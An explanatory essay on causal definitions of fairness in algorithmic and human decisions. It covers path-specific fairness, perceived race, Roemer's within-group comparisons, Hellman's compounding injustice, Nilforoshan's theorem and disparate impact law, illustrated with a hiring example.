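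If the objection is right, labelling department choice as resolving cannot help, because the choice is part of the category of sex and so sex has no influence on it that the label could accept. Removing the label does not help either, because unresolved discrimination also requires a directed path. A 2019 essay in Phenomenal World considers whether one could translate an earlier version of the objection into a list of unfair paths and set their effects to zero. It concludes that path-specific methods try to represent how race shapes a person's experience but do not fully meet the challenge.

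The argument seems to move too quickly from social patterns to individual choices. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a particular Catholic can stop attending Mass and remain Catholic, since their claim is about the category. Similarly, the predominance of men in mathematics may be part of what it means to be a man without one applicant's choice of department being part of that applicant's sex. People treated a female applicant as a girl for years before she chose a department, and that treatment could have causally influenced her choice.

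Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that individual records matter to an analyst only as evidence about general relationships. This answer is stronger against interventions on a whole population. If intervening on a resolving variable means sending every applicant to the same department, the department's social meaning might well change too.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want analysts to draw diagrams of what makes up a social category. They leave open how to decide which features belong in the diagram, and they say analysts would still need a moral theory to determine when acting on those features is wrong.

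### The attribute as someone perceives it

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, study the effect of a decision-maker's perception of a person's race. An experimenter could change this perception without changing anyone's race, by putting a different name on a form. The cause then starts when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race. Anything that happened earlier cannot be an effect of the perception, which helps to prevent post-treatment bias, the error of adjusting for something that the cause has already influenced.

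In the hiring example, A would then be the background entry in the applicant's file. Under this definition, the "cruder test" that flipped only this entry and found an effect of 1 point is the correct one, and the other 9 points are a spurious effect.

The employment record is therefore no longer a mediator but a background variable, like age in the COMPAS graph, and the company can use it freely. It is not a resolving variable, because the entry in the file did not influence it, and it is not a base variable, because it is still associated with the entry. The company could make its score counterfactually fair by removing a single point, which would leave nine tenths of the gap in place.

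The main drawback of studying a decision-maker's perception is that it treats earlier discrimination as background. Suppose a prosecutor brings a more serious charge against a defendant because of race, and a jury then decides the sentence. A study of the jury's perception takes the charge as given. Researchers could study the prosecutor separately, but that study would take the police's decisions as given.

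Some discrimination also has no single decision-maker. *Causation and Manipulation, V*, a post on a Harvard blog, explains that the approach suits a jury in a capital case or one firm facing a lawsuit, but not "the public" or all employers in the United States. With so many people involved, there is no clear moment when the perception begins, and the usual assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome becomes hard to interpret. An employment record that many employers shaped over twenty years is one example.

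Weinberger adds that perceived race cannot simply replace race in a causal graph. A recruiter's perception today cannot explain why an applicant already lacks qualifications, so a graph that includes both the effect of race on qualifications and the effect of perception on hiring needs a separate variable for race. He also considers an employer who rejects a white applicant after mistaking them for Black. If only perception matters, this is racial discrimination. Weinberger prefers to require that the perception be accurate, and accepts that the applicant may not count as a victim of racial discrimination. That is hard to defend, since the employer acted for the same reason as one who rejects a Black applicant for being Black.

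### A bundle of alterable conditions

Another approach is to replace race with conditions that someone could change. According to Madras and colleagues, Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed in 2014 that an estimated effect of race can be read as the effect of intervening on related variables. For example, researchers could ask how much of a health gap would remain if Black people had the same income distribution as white people. In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which experimenters can alter.

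The hiring company could ask what would happen if applicants with a migrant background had the same distribution of employment records as those born locally. The influence that passes through the record would disappear, so the gap would fall from 10 points to 5. This calculation changes employment records rather than anyone's background, and it uses A only to identify whose records to change.

If we take the bundle literally, however, the employment record may be part of A. It then cannot mediate between A and the score, so it cannot be a resolving variable. When the company labelled the record as resolving, only 5 points were unfair. If the record is part of A, the 5 points that pass through it are also unfair, so all 10 are unfair unless the company labels the test as resolving. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would not automatically draw this conclusion, because they do not think that acting on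 part of a social category is always wrong.

The approach therefore needs a rule for what belongs in the bundle. Weinberger objects that Sen and Wasow don't provide one and say little about how the sticks relate to the whole. Timing may settle whether some attributes belong. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* distinguishes a family's socioeconomic position at a child's birth, which may be a confounder, from that person's own position as an adult, which may be a mediator. A researcher can adjust for either and report the remaining gap as an effect of race. That gap is the effect of race free of that confounding if the researcher adjusts for the family's position at birth, but only the direct effect if they adjust for the person's adult position.

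Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to this kind of question too, because race might mean something different in a world where neighbourhoods and family incomes were equal. This objection may not matter to a government that wants to know how much a schooling programme would reduce a pay gap, but the answer would not show whether any employer had discriminated.

### Names and other signals

Kilbertus and colleagues also avoid changing race directly, by intervening on proxies such as names. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues mention changing the name on an application or hiding a person's appearance as ways to avoid the problem of "changing an individual's race". In the best-known experiment of this kind, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés with stereotypically white or Black names, and found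 that the names affected how many callbacks the fictional applicants received.

Researchers have to choose the names carefully. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records and a survey to find names that people associated with each group. They rejected Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American names, because survey respondents did not perceive them that way.

Their test is narrower than the definition of proxy discrimination. A model that marks down all long names would violate that definition even if name length had nothing to do with ethnicity. Weinberger calls the narrower test a signal manipulation, in which the experimenter changes a signal from the value it would have if the person belonged to one group to the value it would have if they belonged to the other.

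Sometimes researchers can block a signal instead of changing it. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night, on the assumption that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger disparity by day would be evidence that officers were using race to decide whom to stop.

Weinberger thinks such tests are compatible with race being a social construct. The value people place on an authentic painting is also a social convention. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. Authenticity affects the price, although the researcher changes only the signal of it.

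He makes the same point with an example Kohler-Hausmann used against counterfactual tests. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Putting a cape on a Non-Royal would not explain why Royals have their privileges, but it would show whether people treat Royals differently.

This is a good defence of the arrow from race to a decision, but it gives less support to an arrow from race to schooling or employment. In the hiring example, changing the signal of background reveals 1 point, and the other 9 depend on arrows that the experiment does not test. Weinberger's own hiring graph includes an arrow from race to qualifications, so qualifications are a mediator. He still holds them fixed, because he assumes that an employer who considers them is not thereby discriminating. He acknowledges that this is a moral assumption.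 An analyst makes the same judgement by calling qualifications a resolving variable.

Signals are also harder to manipulate when people meet in person. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics commissioned a play in which actors of the opposite gender copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male version of Hillary Clinton than they had to Clinton herself, and some asked why he smiled so much.

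This does not necessarily mean that viewers had not discriminated against Clinton, because people may interpret a man's smile differently from a woman's. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, but then other gestures would need adjusting too, and it is unclear where to stop. Weinberger concedes that when the list of signals has no clear end, claims about the effect of gender no longer have a clear causal meaning. He thinks cases vary in difficulty, with written applications among the easier ones.

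### What a perception of race contains

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann returned to the debate in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), which questions whether perceived race is any easier to isolate. Researchers who study prosecutors, for example, often want to estimate

$$E[Y(D=b, X=x) - Y(D=w, X=x)]$$

Here D is whether the prosecutor perceives the suspect as Black (b) or white (w), X stands for the other features of the case, and Y is the decision to bring charges. The formula changes D and holds X fixed.

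People interpret X in light of D. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite research by Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard, who found that people are more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing is Black. X also affects how people perceive D. Jonathan Freeman and colleagues found that observers were more likely to categorise people in high-status clothing as white and people in low-status clothing as Black.

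One example of the problem is an anthropologist who visits a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick, and who sometimes has warts and a pointed hat. The anthropologist may think she has changed only whether people perceive the woman as a witch. But her audience sees either a witch casting a spell or a woman talking to herself while moving a branch.

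An experimentalist can reasonably reply that the woman's movements are the same in both scenes, and that the hat has its effect partly through how the audience interprets them. The total effect of the hat and warts is therefore well defined, but problems arise when researchers try to remove part of it.

Studies have found that names people associate with Black Americans also lead them to make assumptions about social class and criminal records. In a hypothetical experiment, applicants with such names receive 3 fewer callbacks per 100 applications. When the résumés also mention a middle-class upbringing and a clean criminal record, the difference falls to 1. A researcher might report the remaining 1 as the effect of race and attribute the other 2 to assumptions about class and crime.

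Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would ask why those assumptions are not part of perceiving race. The evidence on names suggests that perceiving race does involve such beliefs. A researcher who accepts this but still removes them is relying on a view about which kinds of unequal treatment are discriminatory. In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, researchers may make such judgements but should state and defend them openly. Schooling can raise the same question. A degree printed on a résumé is a fact about the applicant, but an employer's assumptions about its quality may be part of how the employer perceives the applicant's race.

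This brings the two sides closer. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explicitly allow that discrimination can be tested empirically, and Weinberger agrees that social and moral assumptions determine what an experimenter should vary. They still disagree about how much a causal test shows. Weinberger argues that the law needs to distinguish rejection because of race from rejection out of dislike alone, which requires asking whether race made a difference. The earlobe example suggests that making a difference is not enough. Both claims could be true, since a causal effect may be necessary but not sufficient for this kind of discrimination.

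It is harder to settle how to distinguish race from other characteristics. Weinberger admits that signal manipulation offers no new way to separate race from class, because choosing the signals already assumes a way to separate them. He suspects that sociologists and historians are better placed than experimenters to address the question. One auditor might give two fictional applicants different names but the same school, while another changes the school too, because they consider segregated schooling part of what race means. Both could run their experiments correctly and report different effects of race, and the callback rates would not show which auditor chose the right pair of résumés.

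## Arguments about which paths are unfair

Even if the two auditors agreed on what race means and everyone accepted the same causal graph, someone would still have to decide which paths are fair. Mitchell and colleagues think causal graphs help because they make value judgements explicit. An employer who thinks race may fairly affect hiring through education has to mark that path as acceptable, and others can then object. But marking a path as acceptable doesn't explain why it is. People who offer reasons usually appeal to what applicants chose, what the position requires, whether the path passes on an earlier wrong, or what would happen if decision-makers had to block it.

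### Choice

The appeal to choice draws on luck egalitarianism, a view that the philosophers Ronald Dworkin, G. A. Cohen and Richard Arneson developed in different versions. Roughly, it holds that inequalities are unjust when they come from bad luck, such as a disability, and just when people are responsible for them. On this view, an attribute's influence is fair when it passes through something that people freely chose.

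Suppose a student has equally good marks in mathematics and literature, knows how many applicants each department rejects, and applies to literature because she likes it better. If literature rejects her, she has little basis for complaining that mathematics would have been easier to get into. Plečko and Meinshausen similarly suggest that an analyst of the Berkeley admissions data might leave department choice unadjusted if one could argue that it is "a choice everybody is free to make".

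An arrow from sex to department means that some women would have applied elsewhere if they had been men. This doesn't by itself mean their choices weren't free, because everyone's tastes have causes. But when thousands of women choose differently from thousands of men, something must have pushed many of them the same way. Bickel and his colleagues believed that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

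Even a free choice can carry an unfair penalty. Applicants choose which department to apply to, but the university decides how many places each department has. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) makes a similar point about pay. Women may work in low-paid fields because people steered them there, but some fields may also pay badly because many women work in them. In the second case, a woman could choose her field freely and still have a complaint about its low pay.

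People also adapt their choices to discrimination they expect. Suppose a training course can lead to a job that is worth 10 units to whoever gets it. Employers hire half of the locally born people who complete the course but only a quarter of those with a migrant background, so the course is worth 5 units to the first group and 2.5 to the second. The money and effort required amount to between 0 and 10 units per person, spread evenly in both groups. If people take the course whenever it is worth more to them than this amount, 50% of locally born people will train but only 25% of those with a migrant background. Nobody is forced to choose either way, and the groups don't differ in tastes or talent, but a third of the untrained people with a migrant background (25 out of 75) would have trained if employers had treated them like locally born people.

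*Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) describes how such a pattern can sustain itself. Employers notice that fewer members of a group have a skill, so they treat membership as a sign that someone lacks it. This gives members even less reason to acquire the skill. An analyst who labels training a resolving variable because people choose it would let a hiring score pass on the effects of this cycle.

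The course is open to everyone, and some people with a migrant background do take it, but their expected reward is half that of other people. Holding both groups to the same standard of effort is therefore more demanding for people with a migrant background.

### Roemer's comparison within groups

The economist John Roemer proposed a way round this problem in 1993. Society first lists the circumstances for which nobody should be held responsible, and sorts people into types that share them. It then judges how hard someone has tried by their rank among people of the same type. In Roemer's example, a steelworker who smoked for decades may have shown as much restraint as a professor who smoked for a few years, if each ranks in the middle of their own type.

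Let F₀ be the distribution of employment records among applicants with a migrant background, and F₁ the distribution among locally born applicants. Two records x₀ and x₁ then show equal effort if

$$F_0(x_0) = F_1(x_1)$$

In the hiring example, local birth adds 2 points to everyone's record, so the company could count a record of 5 from an applicant with a migrant background the same as a record of 7 from a locally born applicant. This would remove all 5 points of influence that pass through the record, but would still reward people who did better than others in their own group. So even someone who believes that employment records mostly reflect choices has a reason not to call the records resolving.

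The program fairadapt also matches people by rank, but only to estimate what their records would have been with a different attribute. Roemer uses rank to decide which people to compare, and this does not depend on counterfactuals.

His rule works best for quantities such as years of employment. Departments have no natural order, so it is unclear what it would mean for two applicants to have the same rank. In the training example, all the untrained people share one rank, so the rule cannot identify the third of them who would have trained under fair conditions.

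The list of circumstances is a harder problem. If it includes parents' income, childhood neighbourhood and inherited temperament, each type shrinks towards a single person, so there is nobody to compare. Roemer leaves the list to political decision. This is reasonable for a society designing a tax system, but a company can't get a political decision on whether employment gaps belong on the list. Its customers may also object that rank within a group doesn't show whether someone can do the job. A surgeon who learned more than 90% of people with equally poor schooling did may still know too little to operate.

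### Relevance

A different argument is based on the customers' objection. Employers hire people because they need certain work done. If a mediator measures something the work requires, employers may reject people who lack it, and any influence the attribute has through that mediator is fair.

This is persuasive for physical strength in heavy manual work. If a removal company hires people who can't lift a wardrobe, the people working with them may get hurt. Medicine is an even clearer case. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) mentions that a fair model should keep the influence of gender on disease risk. A model that ignored this influence would give some patients worse care in order to treat everyone alike.

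But relevance to performance doesn't explain why Plečko and Meinshausen decline to label strength as resolving when a college recruits for an athletics training programme. Strength helps athletes too. The difference must lie in the programme's purpose. Eidelson, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, defines merit as whatever qualities serve the purpose that justifies having unequal positions. A college may run its programme so that students of both sexes can train and compete. The relevant quality is then an applicant's strength compared with others of the same sex, which is Roemer's comparison again.

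One objection to this is that selectors can make almost anything relevant by redescribing their purpose. A restaurant owner might say that the restaurant exists to please its customers, who prefer waiters with a local accent. Under Scanlon's definition, a purpose counts only if it justifies the inequality, and catering to prejudice doesn't. This answers the objection, but it means that someone has to judge the purpose before judging the path.

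A trait's relevance to a job may also justify only a pass mark, even if selectors want to rank applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 30 jobs that involve lifting 25 kilograms, and 90 of the men and 60 of the women can lift that much. If the company draws names at random from those 150, it will hire 18 men and 12 women on average. If it hires the 30 strongest, it may hire only men, and relevance doesn't justify this ranking because the extra strength is of no use in the job.

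Most selectors can't observe the quality they want and have to predict it. Eidelson points out that this makes matters worse for disadvantaged groups, since their best members tend to look less like the typical high performer. For example, 40 of 100 locally born applicants and 20 of 100 applicants with a migrant background would do excellent work. The company has 60 jobs but knows only who attended a well-known school:

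| | Locally born | Migrant background |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent, attended the school | 32 | 8 |
| Excellent, did not attend | 8 | 12 |
| Others, attended the school | 12 | 8 |
| Others, did not attend | 48 | 72 |

In both groups, people who attended the school are much more likely to be excellent, so the company does best by hiring all 60 of them. Only 16 of these have a migrant background, compared with 20 of the 60 people who are actually excellent. The company misses 60% of the excellent applicants with a migrant background and 20% of the other excellent applicants. School attendance is relevant evidence, but relying on it makes the gap in hiring between the groups larger than the real difference in ability.

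Better predictions would shrink this extra gap but leave the rest. If the company could identify all the excellent applicants, two thirds of the people it hired would still be locally born. A defender of relevance would see nothing wrong with that. Whether that view is right may depend on why the groups differ in ability.

### Prior injustice

In one of Hellman's examples, Aliyah went to a school that received an unjustly small share of public money, so she lacks skills that employers want. An employer who rejects her for lacking those skills relies on relevant facts, but Hellman argues that the employer still compounds the injustice, and that this is a moral reason against the decision.

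On her account, someone compounds an injustice if two conditions hold:

- They take the injustice, or its immediate effects, as their reason for acting.
- Their action adds to the harm that the victim has suffered, or entrenches it.

The clearest hypothetical case in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner abused her. Victims of abuse are more likely to die, so the higher price is accurate, but it adds a financial loss to the harm of the abuse. The paper also discusses a real case from 1969, in which a US court ruled against a seniority system that kept African Americans out of a company's better-paid jobs. Seniority can be relevant to promotion, but here it carried earlier discrimination into later decisions.

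Hellman separates injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that the data record accurately. If biased managers underrate women, their reviews are wrong, and better reviews would solve the problem. If a poor school leaves its pupils with fewer skills, even a perfect test will show the difference. In a causal graph, the managers' bias is an arrow from the attribute to the measure, bypassing true performance, while the school's effect runs through the skill. Methods such as BaBE, which estimates a hidden skill from a distorted test, can correct for the managers' bias but not for the school's effect.

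### Does this condemn nearly every path?

Unjust treatment tends to affect many parts of a person's life. Hellman describes Darnell, who earns little because employers discriminated against him. A bank that avoids relying on his income might turn to his credit history, health and marital status, but his low income and the discrimination may have damaged all of these. Forbidding every path that carries an earlier injustice may leave a lender with only base variables.

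Hellman replies that compounding an injustice is a reason against a decision, which stronger reasons can outweigh. For example, people who suffered abuse may be more likely to become abusive, but nobody has to stay with a violent partner to avoid compounding that injustice. In hiring, she accepts that her principle may change only close decisions. If the company gave 2 points' weight to avoiding compounding an injustice, an applicant with an unjustly broken employment record and a score of 18 would rank above someone with 19 but below someone with 21. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) gives history a similarly limited role. History should inform which variables a model uses and which disparities take priority, but it may not settle which fairness criterion to apply.

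This answers the objection, but a reason that comes in degrees doesn't translate into a label that a path either has or lacks. A company could respect Hellman's principle by giving the employment record less weight than its predictive value suggests. This fits Plečko and Meinshausen's upper limit on what a permitted path may carry, but it breaks Plečko and Bareinboim's rule that a permitted path must carry its full effect.

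A path label also applies equally to everyone in a group, but injustice happens to individuals. Some applicants with a migrant background have gaps in their records because they took a year off to travel. Hellman says that decision-makers should act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to avoid compounding injustice weakens as injustice becomes a less likely explanation. An employer who can ask an applicant about a gap should therefore do so.

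### Deciders who did no wrong

One objection is that the employer shouldn't have to bear the burden of the state's failure, since it didn't underfund Aliyah's school. Hellman agrees that the state is more to blame. But the employer chooses its hiring criteria and how much weight to give each one, knowing that some applicants lack skills because of injustice, and its own decision causes the new harm.

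The cost can still be too high for one firm. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers. Five are victims of abuse, with expected claims of 1,000 each, and the other 95 have expected claims of 200 each. If everyone pays the average, the price is 240. A competitor that turns away victims can charge 200 and attract the other 95. The first insurer is left with five customers who each pay 240 but have expected claims of 1,000. Hellman concludes that a law binding all insurers may be necessary, and cites a count of 42 US states that restrict this kind of pricing. A hiring company has a similar problem if its competitors take the most productive applicants, although the loss per person is probably smaller.

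Eidelson doubts that innocent deciders do anything wrong in such cases. He imagines a parole board that uses a personality test to predict violence. One prisoner fails the test because child abuse made him more prone to violence. The board would use the same test in a world without child abuse, so its reasons have nothing to do with the abuse. Eidelson thinks the board owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous. The insurer is different because it uses the assault itself to set a price, which can suggest that it finds the assault acceptable.

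Hellman has replied that compounding an injustice is wrong regardless of what it expresses, and that the two of them may simply have different intuitions. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) suggests a test that falls between their positions. Evidence passes if it would still be informative in a world without the injustice. Knowledge of building regulations would pass, because builders would need it in any world. An entry for migrant background would probably fail if it predicts performance only because of how schools and employers treated people.

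### Whether the path matters at all

Another criticism challenges the whole idea of labelling paths. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a simpler duty explains our intuitions better: we should not harm people further when injustice has already left them worse off.

Suppose Aliyah and a man called Tomas both fail a job test. Aliyah failed because her school was underfunded. Dishonest landlords took most of Tomas's savings, but this had no effect on his score. Under Hellman's principle, only rejecting Aliyah compounds an injustice. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's duty, the company has just as much reason not to reject Tomas, although no causal path connects the landlords to his score. If Lippert-Rasmussen is right, an analyst should ask who is badly off and how much the decision would hurt them, instead of tracing paths from an injustice to the decision.

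Hellman could answer that the employer's relationship to the two applicants differs, because the employer penalizes Aliyah, but not Tomas, for the effects of an injustice. Many people would feel that difference, but it is less obvious that it should count for more than how badly off each applicant is.

Eidelson's own view also does not rely on paths. He objects to patterned inequality, in which disadvantage follows lines such as race or gender. It feeds stereotypes, isolates people from those who could help them, and makes bad outcomes for one person more damaging to others in the same group. These harms would be just as serious if the pattern had arisen innocently. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes Hellman as concerned that the starting point is illegitimate, and Eidelson as concerned with how severe the resulting pattern is.

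The two views differ on height requirements for prison guards, which exclude far more women than men. Nobody wronged women by making them shorter on average, so Hellman's principle gives no grounds for objecting to the exclusion, but Eidelson can object to it. Spurious effects also matter on his view, because a gap that comes from family wealth or age reinforces the pattern as much as one that the attribute caused.

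*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* separates them in another way, with a hypothetical algorithm that helps doctors detect an eye disease in people with diabetes. At least 20% of diabetics belong to a disadvantaged minority, but only 7.3% of patients referred to specialists do, because discrimination has pushed many members into insecure jobs and they can't afford time off for screening. If the algorithm leads to 1,000 more referrals in the same proportions, about 73 will go to the minority. The earlier injustice affects who benefits, and the gap between the groups grows. Yet no patient is worse off, so a clinic that uses the algorithm hardly compounds the injustice in Hellman's sense. Blocking the path by withholding the algorithm would deny those 73 people their referrals.

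### Consequences

Cases like this suggest judging a policy by its results. Eidelson accepts that doing so can count against closing a gap. Suppose a bank relaxes its criteria so that more Black applicants get mortgages, but many of them then default and lose their homes. If the stricter criteria would have left Black families better off overall, his argument supports those criteria, even though they produce a larger disparity in lending.

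Nilforoshan and colleagues studied what happens when decision-makers design policies to satisfy causal definitions of fairness. In their main example, a college knows each applicant's race and test score and can admit only a limited share of applicants. Race affects earlier educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and the test score. The college might accept race's influence through preparation but reject the direct path from opportunities to the test score, since that path may reflect coaching rather than ability.

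They assume that everyone with a stake in admissions values an applicant according to

$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot 1[\text{applicant is from the underrepresented group}]$$

Here x stands for the applicant's race and test score. People may disagree about λ, the value they place on diversity, but it can't be negative. The researchers prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning the college could adopt another policy, within the same number of places, that all of these people would prefer.

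In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policies under both counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness admitted everyone with the same probability. Such a lottery can reduce the number of students who graduate. Suppose a college has 200 places and 500 applicants from each of two groups, whose average chances of graduating are 60% and 50%. A lottery would admit about 100 from each group, and about 110 of the 200 would graduate. The college could instead admit the 90 strongest applicants from the first group, each with a 90% chance of graduating, and the 110 strongest from the second, each with an 80% chance. About 169 would then graduate, and the second group would get more of the places.

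### Why fairness can require a lottery

The proof is easiest to follow for counterfactual fairness, which forbids every path. Let d(x) be the probability that the college admits an applicant with characteristics x, and let X′ be the characteristics the applicant would have had if their race had been different. Fairness requires

$$d(x) = \sum_{x'} d(x')\,P(X'=x' \mid X=x)$$

In words, the applicant's chance of admission must equal the average chance over all the characteristics they might have had. The argument then runs as follows:

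1. Find the applicant with the highest chance of admission, say 80%. The average over their counterfactual test scores must also be 80%.
2. No score carries a chance above 80%, so the average can be 80% only if each of those scores carries exactly 80%.
3. If the applicant might have had any score at all, everyone in the other group has an 80% chance.
4. Now take anyone else in the first group, however low their score. Their chance is an average over people in the other group, all of whom have 80%, so it is 80% too.

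The third step requires the strong assumption that an applicant with any given score might have had any other score if their race had been different. If the college also knew the applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, then age would be the only base variable. The college could admit by age, but it would have to ignore the test.

The result does not hold if changing race would shift every score by the same amount, as in the hiring example, where local birth adds exactly 10 points. The company could accept applicants with a migrant background who score at least 18 and locally born applicants who score at least 28. Each person would get the same decision with either background, and the company would still hire the strongest people in each group. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such constant shifts rare, which seems right.

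Besides a constant shift, another exception arises if people keep their rank, as fairadapt assumes. Each score again has only one counterfactual counterpart, and the college could admit the top 20% of each group. So whether fairness requires a lottery or a sensible pair of cut-offs depends partly on how each person's actual and counterfactual scores are related, which nobody can check.

The equal-probability lottery also depends on requiring fairness at every combination of race and test score. Some versions of path-specific fairness require it only on average within broader classes of applicants. These versions don't force a lottery, but the researchers say the policies that satisfy them are typically still dominated. Their theorem assumes at least two such classes, so it doesn't cover a requirement that applies only to the average over all applicants.

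### What the theorem leaves out

The claim that every stakeholder would prefer another policy covers only stakeholders who agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. They must also care only about how many students graduate and how diverse the class is. This excludes anyone who thinks that losing points for lack of coaching wrongs an applicant, whatever the results. The theorem shows that following this principle means giving up some graduates, some diversity or both, but it doesn't show that the principle is wrong.

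For simplicity, it also ignores the effects that students have on one another. These effects would matter to someone like Eidelson, who values integration because of what people learn from working and studying together.

A different reply is that a criterion can diagnose unfairness without serving as a design rule, since enforcing it directly could be bad policy. For example, an audit might find that unequal access to coaching accounts for 6 points of a 10-point gap in admissions. Instead of responding with a lottery, the college could offer free coaching, choose a test for which coaching is less useful, or put money into schools. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that causal graphs can help people find places to intervene before anyone makes a decision.

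The theorem doesn't apply to this use, because Nilforoshan and colleagues explicitly examine the definitions as design principles. But if only a lottery passes, a simple verdict can't distinguish a careful admissions policy from a bigoted one, because both fail. A useful diagnosis has to report how large the forbidden influence is. It also has to include some account of what to do next, which means considering the consequences again.

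Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraint and include the value of diversity in the goal. The college would then set a separate cut-off for each group, wherever it gives the best results. They acknowledge that this requires estimates of how decisions affect people, and agreement on how much diversity is worth. A committee that can't agree on which paths are unfair may find it just as hard to agree on λ.

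### The price of blocking a path

An analyst who does block paths can at least measure what each one costs. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, compare how much blocking a path reduces the disparity between groups with how much it increases prediction error:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{reduction in disparity}}{\text{increase in prediction error}}$$

For example, if blocking the direct path closes 6 points of a gap and causes 1 extra mistake per 100 decisions, its ratio is 6. If blocking the path through a job test closes 10 points but causes 5 extra mistakes, its ratio is 2. A decision-maker who wants the most equality for the least error would start with the direct path. The higher ratio means only that blocking the direct path causes fewer extra mistakes for each point closed, not that the path is more unfair, because correcting a grave injustice may cause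 many extra mistakes.

The loss of accuracy from making a score fairer also depends on what counts as a mistake. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) discusses earlier work which found that fairness and accuracy seem to conflict when the test data are as biased as the training data. When the test used simulated fair outcomes instead, the two improved together. In the hiring example, if managers mark down employees with a migrant background, a score with the same bias will match the managers' reviews well. Correcting the score would appear to make it less accurate, even if the corrected score identified the best workers more reliably.

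Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* that a group's disadvantage with respect to one benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. He also objects that group averages hide how individuals fare. This is a fair warning against reading too much into a single score, but a hiring company cannot assess the overall distribution, and few people would call the present one just.

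### The employment record and the job test

The hiring company can apply these arguments to its own score. Suppose, as before, that the job test (R) covers building regulations, which locally born applicants know better partly because they grew up around them. Suppose also that discrimination by earlier employers explains the gap in employment records (X).

The arguments from choice, relevance and prior injustice all imply that the 1 point background adds directly is unfair. Relevance and prior injustice conflict over the 3 points along A → X → R → Y. The job requires the knowledge, but some applicants lack it because other employers kept them out of jobs where they would have learned it. Choice and relevance conflict over the 4 points along A → R → Y, since nobody chooses where they grow up. If anyone can easily learn the regulations before the test, that conflict largely disappears, and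 the company could help by sending every applicant the rulebook.

| Argument | A → X → Y (2 points) | A → R → Y (4 points) | A → X → R → Y (3 points) | Unfair points, including the direct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Unfair, because other employers made the decisions | Unfair, unless anyone could easily learn the regulations | Unfair, with the same exception | 10, or 3 with the exception |
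| Relevance | Unfair, unless steady employment predicts good work | Fair, because the job requires the knowledge | Fair, for the same reason | 3, or 1 if the record is relevant |
| Prior injustice | Unfair | Fair, because growing up elsewhere is not a wrong | Unfair, but the need for the knowledge may outweigh this | 6 |
| Consequences | Drop the record if it predicts little | Keep the test if untrained staff would build badly | Keep the test, and consider teaching the regulations | No fixed number, because the argument compares policies |

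## How law, professions and the public draw the line

A company that can't decide between these arguments still has to obey the law, which already treats some influences as acceptable and others as discriminatory. Medical researchers and test designers have their own rules. Most of these rules are older than causal fairness analysis, but they make some of the same distinctions as its labels.

### Treatment, impact and business necessity

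In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts recognise two kinds of claim. In a disparate treatment case, the worker must show that the employer intentionally treated them worse because of one of these attributes. A disparate impact case concerns a practice that looks neutral but excludes more people from one group.

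The Supreme Court accepted the second kind of claim in 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power. The company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the company lost anyway. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion written inside the US Justice Department, sets out how such a case now proceeds:

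1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that, at the second step, workers had to prove a practice had no business justification. Congress moved that burden to employers in 1991.

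### Practices instead of paths

The law starts from what the employer does, so it would divide the 10-point gap in the hiring example by the criteria that the company uses:

| Criterion | Points it adds to the gap | Paths it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for background | 1 | A → Y |
| Employment record | 2 | A → X → Y |
| Job test | 7 | A → R → Y and A → X → R → Y |

If the company proves that the test is related to the job, all 7 points are lawful, including the 3 that began with other employers' discrimination. The 3 points outside those 7 are the same ones that stay unfair when an analyst labels the test as resolving. So business necessity works like a label on a variable, and a judge who applies it has no obvious way to permit one path through the test and forbid the other.

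The doctrine differs from the labels in other respects. Its first step doesn't depend on how the groups came to differ. If locally born applicants live in stronger job markets because of early arrival, the attribute didn't cause that difference, but the company's criteria still turn it into a gap in scores.

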